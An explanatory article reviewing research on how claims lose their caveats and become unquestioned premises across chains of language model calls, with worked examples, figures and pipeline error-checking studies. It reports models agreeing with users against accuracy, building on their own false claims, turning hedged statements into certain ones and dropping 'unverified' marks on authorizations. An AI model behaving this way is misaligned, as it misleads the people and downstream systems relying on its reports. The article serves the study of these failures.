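# How confident claims become unquestioned premises across chains of language model calls

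## What happens when one model's output becomes another's input

A call is one run of a large language model, which reads one text input and produces one text output. The context of a call is everything in that input, which can include instructions, documents, tool results, and earlier messages. The model can use only this context and what it learned in training.

Developers often link model calls by having a program copy the output of one into the input of the next. The point where this happens is called a handoff. The upstream model writes the message, and the downstream model, or receiver, works from it. The two may well be the same model with different instructions. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of calls in which each call works on the output of the previous ones.

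Suppose a city uses a pipeline of three model calls to estimate the cost of free buses. The research call finds no current passenger count and guesses: "probably around 40,000 paid rides a day, though I found no recent figure." The analysis call multiplies this by 300 service days and a $2 fare, and reports $24 million a year in lost fares. The writing call receives only that report and writes that free buses will cost the city $24 million a year. Each call followed its instructions and the multiplication is right, but the guess has become a premise, a claim that a model reasons from without checking whether it is true. If the real count is 25,000 rides, the loss is $15 million. The writing call had no way to detect the error because the analysis report left out the research call's caveat.

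Messages can also travel in both directions, so that each model is both upstream and downstream of the others. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which several instances of a model first answer a question separately. A program then pastes each instance's answer into the contexts of the others and asks for an updated response, and it can repeat this for several rounds.

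Much of the research on exchanges between models grew out of work on single models and their users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy, or agreement with someone's stated view at the expense of accuracy, in five assistants. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when the user objected. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found models inventing support for their own earlier errors. Around the same time, Du and colleagues had models debate each other to raise accuracy. Three instances debating for two rounds got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, against 67.0% for one instance alone, though the researchers remarked that the models were rather agreeable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) still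 found sycophancy in two later models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Accumulation and hardening

Two different things can go wrong in a long pipeline, and people often confuse them. The first is that errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and no later step corrects an earlier one, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. This holds whether models or people do the steps, and it requires no other assumption about how one step treats another's work.

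A claim hardens when later steps stop treating it as possibly false, so the chance of catching an error in it falls as it moves along the chain. Suppose an error enters at the first step and has nine more steps to pass. If each later step has a 20% chance of catching it, the error reaches the end about 13% of the time (0.8 to the ninth power). If the chance per step is 2%, it reaches the end about 83% of the time, even though the first step is equally error-prone in both cases. In the bus example, the second and third calls add no mistakes of their own, so accumulation can't account for the result.

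Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number. It is, but the model answered no and offered 13 × 745 as a factorization (the product is 9,685). Asked in a fresh session whether 13 divides 9,677, the same model correctly answered no. Across three sets of 500 questions, on primes, US senators and flight connections, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false supporting claims when shown them separately, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models could therefore often have caught the error, but once a wrong answer was in the context, they built on it. The study tested 2023 models on questions chosen to be hard to answer immediately, and the errors built up within one output rather than across a handoff between models.

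Something similar happens with claims from outside. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve open-weight models a proposed answer, once with a request to judge it and once as an input to solving the problem. On logic puzzles, models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them. Evidently, a model can recognize that a claim is wrong when asked and still rely on it otherwise. Remedies that make each step more accurate therefore reduce the accumulation of errors, but they don't remove a claim that models already treat as a premise.

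### When a receiver should follow its source

A receiver can still have good reason to trust what it reads. Suppose it answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly, the upstream model answers 85% correctly, and their errors are independent. The upstream model is right and the receiver wrong on 0.85 × 0.30 = 25.5% of questions, and the reverse is true on 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5%. The upstream model is right in about 71% of their disagreements, so the receiver should usually switch to its answer, although switching will be a mistake in the other 29%.

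Better evidence on the particular case changes the result. If a document in the receiver's context makes its own answer 95% likely, the same calculation gives the source only a 23% chance of being right. Under these assumptions, the receiver should keep its answer whenever its confidence in that answer exceeds the source's 85% reliability.

Kawada and Kellis give a general rule for a rational receiver. The receiver starts with the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) it would assign to an answer without the message, then adds a term for how reliable the source is and how likely it is to produce that particular answer by mistake. Under this rule, the prior log-odds have a weight of one. In nine models doing multi-step arithmetic, the measured weight was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models discounted their own prior answers once another candidate appeared.

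The same paper makes precise the idea that a source can be good for one reader and bad for another. Let G be the receiver's accuracy alone, P⁺ its accuracy after a correct message and P⁻ its accuracy after a wrong one. Consulting the source pays only if the source's reliability exceeds

(G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻).

A receiver that scores 70% alone, 95% after correct messages and 30% after wrong ones benefits from the messages only if their source is right more than about 62% of the time. For a receiver that scores 90%, 98% and 50%, the threshold is about 83%. Both lose 40 points after a wrong message, but the stronger receiver gains only 8 points after a correct one, compared with 25 for the weaker. In the experiments, the required reliability also rose with the receiver's competence on the question.

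Excess deference is following a source more than its reliability and the receiver's own evidence justify. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define over-reliance similarly for people who take advice from AI. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, they define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and over-reliance as any level above that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. They object to the more common definition, on which good reliance means accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it isn't. That definition doesn't separate the difficulty of judging how likely the AI is to be right from the difficulty of deciding well on the case at hand given what one can see. It also counts a wrong choice the same whether the AI and the person had nearly equal or very different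 chances of being right. Guo, Wu and colleagues also distinguish between the loss from following the AI too often and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. All of this can apply to a downstream model too, which could follow its source exactly as often as it should and still pick the wrong cases.

Shapira and colleagues likewise judge language models' claims by the support available at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can turn out true. By this standard, the analysis call in the bus example was not wrong to use 40,000, because it had no better number. Its mistake was treating the figure as a count even though it came with the statement "I found no recent figure".

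Excess trust is easiest to see when the experimenter states how accurate the source is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and attributed them to a professor, a friend, a dog or a predictor with a stated accuracy. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time carries no information, and one that is never right is evidence against whatever it names. A rational reader would ignore the first and move away from the answer suggested by the second. Two very small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, moved toward the suggested answer in both cases, although a hint that the answer was *not* a given option did push them away from that option. The frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested at least moved in the right direction, following a source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

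A low rate of deference doesn't prove good judgment either. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 5 took up a user's suggestion on 21% of questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 78%. When the suggestion came from an expert, a textbook or a tool, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of all the suggestions were correct, so a model that rejected most of them also rejected some correct ones. *BASIL* (2025), which compares models with a Bayesian benchmark, notes that sycophancy can accidentally move a model closer to the rational answer if the model normally gives evidence too little weight. Even when each reader defers sensibly, a group of readers who follow one another can converge on a wrong answer.

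### Why an extra message should do no harm

A baseline comes from decision theory, where the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can never lower the expected value of a rational agent's decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

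An agent that sees the evidence can choose the best act for each way the evidence might turn out, while an agent that doesn't has to choose one act to cover them all. The informed agent can still choose the same act every time, which amounts to ignoring the evidence, so it can't expect to do worse. Mathematically, the proof is that a sum of maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. Suppose the receiver that scores 70% alone gets messages from a source that is right 60% of the time. If it always follows them, it scores 60%, but it could have ignored them and still scored 70%.

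In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms spells out what the theorem assumes. The agent must be sure that it will update correctly on what it learns and then choose the best act, and looking must not alter the thing observed. To show how correct updating can fail, he imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that makes him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. The prisoner would be better off not looking. For a case where looking alters the thing observed, Skyrms uses a comedy routine in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. A language model is not guaranteed to update correctly, because text in its context can shift its output whether or not the text deserves any weight. So if messages lower a receiver's accuracy over a fair sample of cases, the receiver failed to ignore messages it should have ignored. It may have given the source too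 much weight, or it may have been unable to disregard the text.

The receiver has to be judged over a fair sample of questions. A single wrong answer after a message proves nothing, and even an ideal reader would lose some questions that were selected because the message was wrong. An average effect of zero doesn't show that the receiver uses messages well either, since it can conceal many rescued answers and many ruined ones. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a handoff where one model drafts an answer and a second, with its own evidence, gives the final one. The paper defines the value of a message as the receiver's accuracy with the message minus its accuracy without it. Over five receivers and five benchmarks, the average value was −0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to +3.3, which is no clear net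 harm but also no gain.

### Override rate and harmful conformity

An override occurs when a model that answers a question correctly alone answers it wrongly after reading a message. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of questions the receiver gets right alone. Suppose a receiver gets 140 of 200 questions right without messages. With messages, it misses 21 of those 140, an override rate of 15%. If it also gets 24 of the other 60 questions right after reading the messages, its total rises to 143, so its overall accuracy improves slightly despite the overrides.

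Gong and colleagues measured an overall rate of 11%. They count a receiver as able to solve a question alone only if it succeeds in at least two of three runs, which keeps a lucky guess from later being counted as an override.

The override rate has a weakness as a way to compare models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that it mixes how far a claim shifts a model toward the suggested answer with how strongly the model favored its original answer. A shift of 1.5 units of log-odds overturns a right answer that leads the suggested one by 1 unit, but not one that leads by 2. A model with a low override rate may therefore give the message as much weight as a model with a higher rate, but have been more confident in its original answer.

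Harmful conformity is the percentage of questions with a wrong outside answer on which the model gives that same answer. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) reports 16% harmful conformity on yes/no reading questions when the prompt claimed that nine other language models had all given the wrong answer. But the tested models got roughly 10 to 12% of these questions wrong without any outside answer, and every error on a yes/no question matches the wrong outside answer. The outside answers therefore probably account for only four to six of the 16 percentage points. On open-ended questions, a model is less likely to match the wrong outside answer by chance, so the raw figure needs less correction.

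## How rewriting removes doubt from a claim

In the free-bus pipeline, the analysis call left out the guess's caveat. Doubt can also disappear gradually, through rewrites that each look faithful. Suppose a research call writes a hedged sentence about a software flaw. Later calls paraphrase the sentence, summarize it and save it as a memory note, a short record that future calls read in place of the full history.

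| Version | Text | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Original | According to the vendor, the March update may have fixed the login flaw, and our two tests suggest that it did. | |
| Paraphrase | The vendor reports that the March update fixed the login flaw, and our two tests confirm it. | "may"; "suggest" became "confirm" |
| Summary | The March update fixed the login flaw, as tests confirmed. | the vendor; the number of tests |
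| Memory note | Login flaw fixed in March. | all mention of evidence |

"May" presents the fix as a possibility. Changing "suggest" to "confirm" commits the writer to saying that the fix worked, which "suggest" leaves open. "According to the vendor" shows whose claim it is, which matters because vendors have an interest in reporting that their flaws are gone. These words are easy to lose because the sentence still reads well and keeps its topic and main point without them.

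*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real radiology report that mentioned chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged empty space behind the breastbone. When Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report, it changed the possible explanation to a definite one. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the disease too early.

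### How often rewriting changes certainty

Certainty distortion is a change in how sure a text sounds when a rewrite was supposed to keep its meaning. Belem and colleagues write c(x) for the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the change as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original).

The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. It is the sum of the shares with upward shifts (δ > 0) and downward shifts (δ < 0). It measures only changes in how sure the text sounds, so a rewrite can distort certainty even if the claim is true.

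GPT-5.4 mini compares the original with the rewrite, without knowing which is which, and judges which is more certain on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". The researchers use this comparison instead of calculating c for each text because earlier classifiers that scored single texts gave high scores to almost everything, which left little room to tell a fairly certain text from a very certain one. The model makes each comparison twice, with the order of the texts reversed the second time. If both verdicts favor the same text but by different amounts, the smaller difference counts. If they favor different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

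To validate the method, 129 people compared 240 pairs of texts. They agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator against the average of the others. This suggests the model is at least as good a judge as one person. But any single verdict is noisy, and the rate counts a slight change the same as a clear one, so comparisons between tasks and between directions are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

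The experiment used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, half of which the researchers selected because they expressed uncertainty. Five models paraphrased the scientific sentences and rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. They also paraphrased the radiology sentences and simplified them for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original.

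| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

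Rewriting findings as news changed their certainty the most. Claude Haiku and Gemini often adopted the style of science journalism, with openings like "Researchers have" and strong verbs like "discovered", and dropped the hedges. By the same measure, human journalists had changed the certainty of 23.9% of the findings. The journalists may have had more context than the models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models did more than imitate the average news story.

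Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it in both science and radiology. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science, but in radiology it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it. Llama was balanced on science and in radiology lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

The researchers compared equally large groups of low- and high-certainty sentences, because a sample of mostly tentative sentences, which have more room to become certain, could produce some upward bias by itself. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain sentences and lowered that of 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. So for most models, the mix of sentences doesn't fully explain the bias.

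### Repetition, decoding and prompts

A pipeline may rewrite a claim several times, so Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output over five rounds, comparing each result with the original. In radiology, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain barely changed, so later rounds didn't restore the lost doubt. In science, most of the change happened in the first round, possibly because the science sentences contained about a third as many uncertainty words as the radiology sentences (1.54 per 100 words, against 4.84), which left less for later rounds to remove.

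Random word choice doesn't explain the effect. The main experiments used sampling, in which the model picks each next word partly at random. With greedy decoding, in which it always picks the most likely word, distortion rose by 9 to 20%, mostly through more upward shifts. Apparently, the most likely wording is often the one without the hedge.

Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty made them distort certainty less often. With all three instructions, the average share of rewrites that changed the original's certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9% for news rewrites. Only the instruction about certainty balanced upward and downward shifts, but that balance across many sentences doesn't help someone reading a single sentence that has lost its hedge.

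Larger models also changed the certainty of claims. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than the nano version (46.1% against 44.3%). With whole scientific abstracts, the five original models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The method for matching claims across whole documents has been validated much less than the sentence test.

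### Why the next model reacts to a missing hedge

A missing hedge does more harm if the next model is influenced by a claim's wording as well as its evidence. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested whether wording alone influences models. They gave six models moral disputes, contested yes/no questions and pairs of answers to choose between, and added a remark for or against one answer. The remark was tentative ("I think maybe"), moderately sure or certain, and never included evidence. To calculate their score, they divided how often a model gave an answer when the remark favored it by how often it gave that answer when the remark opposed it, then took the base-10 logarithm.

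On the moral disputes, Mistral Large 3 scored 0.54 when the remark was a tentative plain statement, which means it gave the favored answer about 3.5 times as often as the opposed one. When the plain statement was certain, the score rose to 0.70, or 5 times as often. Most models followed remarks more when they were more certain, but on the contested questions Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the most confident ones. These questions have no agreed answer, so the study measures influence rather than mistakes. Still, a rewrite that turns "may" into "is" will often make the next model more likely to agree, even though the evidence is the same.

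### When an "unverified" mark loses its meaning

Some pipelines explicitly mark whether anyone has checked a claim and with what result. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, examined what happens to such a mark when small open models summarize messages or compress them into memory notes. The original messages stated that some action, such as giving a contractor access to data, was authorized. They attributed this claim to another model and marked it "UNVERIFIED".

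Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 classified 60 summaries and 250 notes by meaning. They marked the authorization's unverified status as preserved if a reader could still tell that nobody had verified the authorization, weakened if the text kept only the source's name or a suggestion to check, and lost if the text presented the authorization as a fact. For example, "Post earnings figures to the blog as per planner's authorization" weakens the status because it names the source but doesn't show that the authorization is unverified.

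The status was missing from 10 to 13% of the summaries, depending on which of the two models classified them. Nearly all of these came from the smallest summarizer, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and three of the five summarizers never omitted it. The status was lost much more often in memory notes, at rates from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama omitted it from none of its 12 summaries. That is a small sample, but the difference suggests that the type of text a call produces can matter more than which model produces it.

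The measured loss also depends heavily on the method used. The word "UNVERIFIED" disappeared from 60 to 100% of the notes, but some of those notes expressed the same thing in other words, so a search for the word would exaggerate the problem. A weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, classified 75% of the summaries as having lost the status, about six times as many as the stronger models did. The stronger models agreed closely with each other, but Hu had no human labels to compare them with.

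A rewrite can also keep a caveat but separate it from its claim. In one output, "Verification not available" appeared as its own sentence after the statement that the action "is authorized and within policy". A reader has to work out whether the caveat applies to the authorization or to something else. Hu found that models deciding whether to allow risky actions generally approved more of them when the unverified status was omitted.

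### Doubt that never reaches the message

A rewrite can remove doubt that was present in the text, but sometimes the upstream model is unsure and its message never shows it. The next call then receives a shaky decision as a finished search query, data field or answer, and this tidy form makes the decision look more reliable than it is. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence laundering.

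The basic example is a model choosing among three search queries. It gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one run, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. If it always picks the most probable query, it sends the same text both times, although the choice was nearly certain in the first run and close to a three-way tie in the second. A downstream model that sees only the query can't distinguish the two runs. It may later detect that the search results are poor, but it must then estimate the risk anew, without access to the original probabilities.

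An answer can hide doubt in the same way. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that has to find out where the composer of *The Dark Knight*'s soundtrack was born. Its search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. It passes on the message that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Both statements are defensible, but the reader doesn't learn that there was a second composer or that the question was ambiguous.

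The paper's main experiment measured how much of the upstream doubt a reader could recover from different kinds of handoff. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times using web search. The researchers grouped the 20 answers by meaning and treated a question as uncertain if its answers were widely spread. The answers to a question fell into about eight groups on average, while a normal handoff would contain just one answer. The researchers then tested how well a predictor could separate the uncertain questions from the stable ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a random uncertain question above a random stable one, so guessing scores 0.5.

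The predictor scored 0.62 with only the final answer. The score rose to 0.67 with a numerical uncertainty score added, 0.79 with a written description of the uncertainty, and 0.87 with data from the model's internal activations. The final answer therefore leaves out most of the doubt, and a description in plain words recovers a good part of it, at least for this one small model.

Shi and colleagues propose attaching internal activations to handoffs for the next model to use. This would require access to both models' internals and a way to make them compatible, which many pipelines don't have. The paper doesn't show that such a pipeline makes fewer mistakes. It includes a chart in which downstream models are less overconfident when they receive an uncertainty signal, but doesn't describe the experiment behind it.

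A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can also express doubt in the reasoning and then omit it from the answer. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, examined 240 responses in which two such models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning expressed uncertainty. Usually the model then made small errors while collecting evidence for the claim, built on them, and ended with a coherent and confident answer. A program that passes on only the answer would leave out the doubt.

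Asking the upstream model to put its doubt into words is of limited use, because its choice of words is not very informative. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared 13 models' hedges with the consistency of their answers. They counted a model as confident in a sentence if its other answers to the same question rarely contradicted it, and calculated the average confidence that went with each hedge. These averages were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and by 12 to 29 points on other datasets.

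Models seemed to rank their hedges fairly consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. Without that option, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The next reader can therefore learn something from whether a claim is hedged, but much less from whether the model wrote "probably" or "possibly". Even a pipeline that preserved every hedge would pass on only a rough signal.

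### Claims that a sentence takes for granted

The memory note "Login flaw fixed in March" is a claim that a reader could still dispute. If the next call writes "Complaints fell after the flaw was fixed," the new sentence makes a claim about complaints and takes the repair for granted. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition. It typically remains when a writer negates the sentence or turns it into a question. "Complaints did not fall after the flaw was fixed" and "Did complaints fall after the flaw was fixed?" both assume the repair.

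Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, list several kinds of expressions that create presuppositions, including verbs like "know" and "regret", verbs of change like "stop", and clauses that begin with "after". People often add the presupposed fact to their beliefs without comment, which linguists call accommodation. They do so more readily when the fact is plausible. If someone says "I have to take my dog to the vet", listeners will usually accept that the speaker has a dog, but they might question the same sentence about a penguin.

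Models may be less likely to challenge a claim when a sentence assumes it than when a sentence states it directly. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this with the positions of German political parties. They asked direct questions about whether a party held a position, and loaded questions such as whether voters had discovered that the party held a position it actually opposed. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the false assumption in only 38.1% of its answers to the loaded questions.

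That comparison exaggerates the effect of presupposition, because half of the direct questions had "yes" as the right answer, and GPT-4o did better on those. On direct questions where the right answer was "no", it was correct 63.6% of the time, which leaves a gap of about 25 percentage points. Two smaller models had gaps of about 30 points. Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the gap, because even on positions where GPT-4o answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the false assumption in all three attempts only 53% of the time.

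A newer experiment compares presupposed falsehoods with asserted ones. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) presented falsehoods about 25 facts to Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, in five ways. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted the falsehood for one to four of the facts. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model accepted it for 18.

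The model often still had the correct fact available. In 25 cases where it repeated the falsehood but the researchers could detect the right answer in its internal activations, removing the part of the activations associated with the false word restored the right answer 11 times. Removing a random part never did. But the model was asked for the truth in one condition and about something else in the other, so Davide and Collovà can't separate the effect of presupposition from the effect of the question. In a pipeline, a presupposed claim and a question about something else will usually occur together. For example, a call that has to explain a fall in complaints isn't asked to check the repair.

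Plausibility probably matters for models too. Sieker and colleagues tested absurd assumptions, such as a far-right politician giving a language course at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected 84% of these, compared with 38% in the study of party positions. Llama-3-8B rejected only 16% and Mistral-7B 2%. Errors in a real pipeline are more likely to be plausible than absurd, so GPT-4o's higher rate may offer little reassurance.

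Having models reason before answering helps only a little. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested models on about 13,000 claims, using requests that ranged from neutral questions to demands for a report confirming the claim. Models that reasoned first still left 26 to 42% of false claims unchallenged on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning handled 84% of false claims correctly after a neutral question, 76% when the request called the claim widely accepted and asked for more evidence, and 59% when the request was to compile a report confirming the claim.

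The last drop doesn't isolate the effect of presupposition, because the model's task also changed. But a writing call in a pipeline often has that same task. In the free-bus example, the call had to turn an analysis into finished prose, and its instructions didn't include checking whether the passenger count was real.

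## How an error changes form along a pipeline and where checks catch it

An error can also become harder to find when later calls change its form. In the free-bus example, anyone with the transit agency's records could check the guess of 40,000 rides a day by looking up one number. To check the $24 million in lost fares, they would first have to work out which ride count, fare and number of days produced it. A sentence like "free buses would strain the city's budget" contains no number to look up.

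Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, give an example from finance. A research call reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. An analysis call uses this number to calculate that costs rose by 8.3%. A writing call attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and a review call approves the text as sound analysis. Singh and Pawar describe the error as passing through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and "invisible". In the last state, the error is part of an approved report and later calls can no longer recover the original mistake.

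### Detection at each stage

To measure how much harder errors become to find, Singh and Pawar built a pipeline of four calls to GPT-4o mini. They gave it 140 questions about company filings from FinanceBench, which also provides expert answers. The research call extracted figures, the analysis call calculated changes and ratios from them, and the writing call turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose. The review call checked the text only for internal consistency. The last three calls couldn't see the filings.

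After the research call, a program altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The researchers then used two detectors to search the output of every stage for these errors. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the right answers, and a simple program compared numbers with reference figures, including the research call's output before the changes. The table shows the percentage of errors each detector found.

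| Output of | GPT-4o | Number matcher | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research call | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analysis call | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writing call | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Review call | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

Detection fell most when the analysis call turned raw figures into derived ones, and fell again when the writing call put them into prose. The review call made little difference. In the final reports, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors, or 23.7%.

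A detector can miss an error because the error is hard to recognize or because the wrong number is no longer in the text. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, only 61% of the wrong values were still in the final report. If the first pipeline dropped a similar share, some of the fall in detection is due to numbers that the writing call left out. But a growth rate calculated from a wrong number can remain after the number itself is gone. Singh and Pawar don't report how many of the 82 missed errors could still have misled a reader.

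A stronger detector catches more errors, but not all of them. Singh and Pawar tested five models on the research call's output, where errors are easiest to find. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Three of the four models with a breakdown by error type caught at least 96% of the wrong percentages, which often looked implausible. The same four caught 49 to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. A large company's costs could plausibly be 20% higher than they are, so a model can't reliably detect such an error without checking the filing. Singh and Pawar estimate that even Qwen would find only 60 to 65% of the errors in the final report, but they calculated this from the measured decline rather than testing it.

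### Gates compared with a final check

A gate is a check at a handoff that can stop, correct or flag a message before it reaches the next call. Singh and Pawar's gates compared the numbers in each message with reference figures, marked the wrong ones and added an instruction for the next call to use the corrected values. The researchers ran a new pipeline, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles, in three versions: without checks, with one check after the last call, and with a gate at each of the three handoffs.

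| | No check | Final check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of the inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced by the right value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's final check couldn't have lowered survival, because it ran after the last call and no later call could act on what it found. The drop of 2.3 percentage points they report is therefore probably random variation between two runs of the same pipeline. They conclude from how small the drop was that the timing of a check matters more than the method, since the final check used the same tool.

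In this comparison, checks worked much better when a later call received their findings. A late check can still find many errors. In the first experiment, the number matcher flagged 67.1% of the errors in the final reports. A final check that sent the report back for revision might remove many of them, but the study didn't include one.

The gates' effect on quality is also uncertain. Reports with a final check scored 0.28 points higher than those without, although the same process produced both. The gates therefore lowered the score by 0.51 points in one comparison and 0.23 in the other. The evaluator also judged only internal consistency and didn't have the right figures, so it couldn't reward a report for being correct. But part of the loss was real, because in 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, a later call removed the wrong value without adding the right one, which left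 a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar found only one false alarm among the 266 interventions.

### Why the model predicts too few surviving errors

Singh and Pawar describe the error's progress as a first-order Markov process, in which the chance of reaching the next state depends only on the current one. They calculate the chance of escaping each gate as one minus the share of errors that the gate caught. The three gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so the escape probabilities are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The predicted chance of surviving all three is their product:

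0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%.

The measured survival rate in this pipeline was 16.2%. The 23.7% from the first experiment need not match the product, because it comes from a pipeline without gates and counts errors that two detectors missed.

The paper attributes the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to rounding, changes of unit and reformatted numbers, which can make a gate miss an error. But the measured escape probabilities already include such misses, so these changes can't explain why the product of those probabilities is too low. A better explanation is that the gates tended to miss the same errors. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the second gate is as likely to catch an error that escaped the first gate as any other error.

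The reported percentages imply that the first gate caught 261 of the 346 errors and that all three together caught 266. The second and third gates therefore caught only 5 of the 85 errors that the first missed, while the model predicts about 48. The remaining 80 errors, or 23.1% of the total, escaped every gate. This figure is close to 23.7% only by coincidence. The survival rate was lower, at 16.2%, presumably because some wrong values dropped out of the text without any gate catching them.

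The 89.3% also overstates how hard errors are to catch in prose. By the time the third gate ran, only 24.6% of the wrong values were still in the text, partly because of the earlier gates, so it could hardly have caught more than a quarter of the original errors. It caught roughly 43% of those still present, using a simple number matcher. The same calculation gives about 78% for the first gate and 74% for the second, so errors do become harder to catch once they are part of a narrative.

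Singh and Pawar sensibly recommend prioritizing the first gate because it catches the most errors, but that gate may not be enough alone. It flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% of the wrong values still appeared in the analysis call's output. That share fell to 24.6% only after the second gate had flagged many of the same errors again. No version of the pipeline had just the first gate, so the study can't show how much the repeated warning contributed.

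*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, a mathematical analysis of models that exchange messages in a network, concludes that false claims can spread before a correction arrives. A correction that is too strong or too late can make the group swing back and forth instead of settling on an answer.

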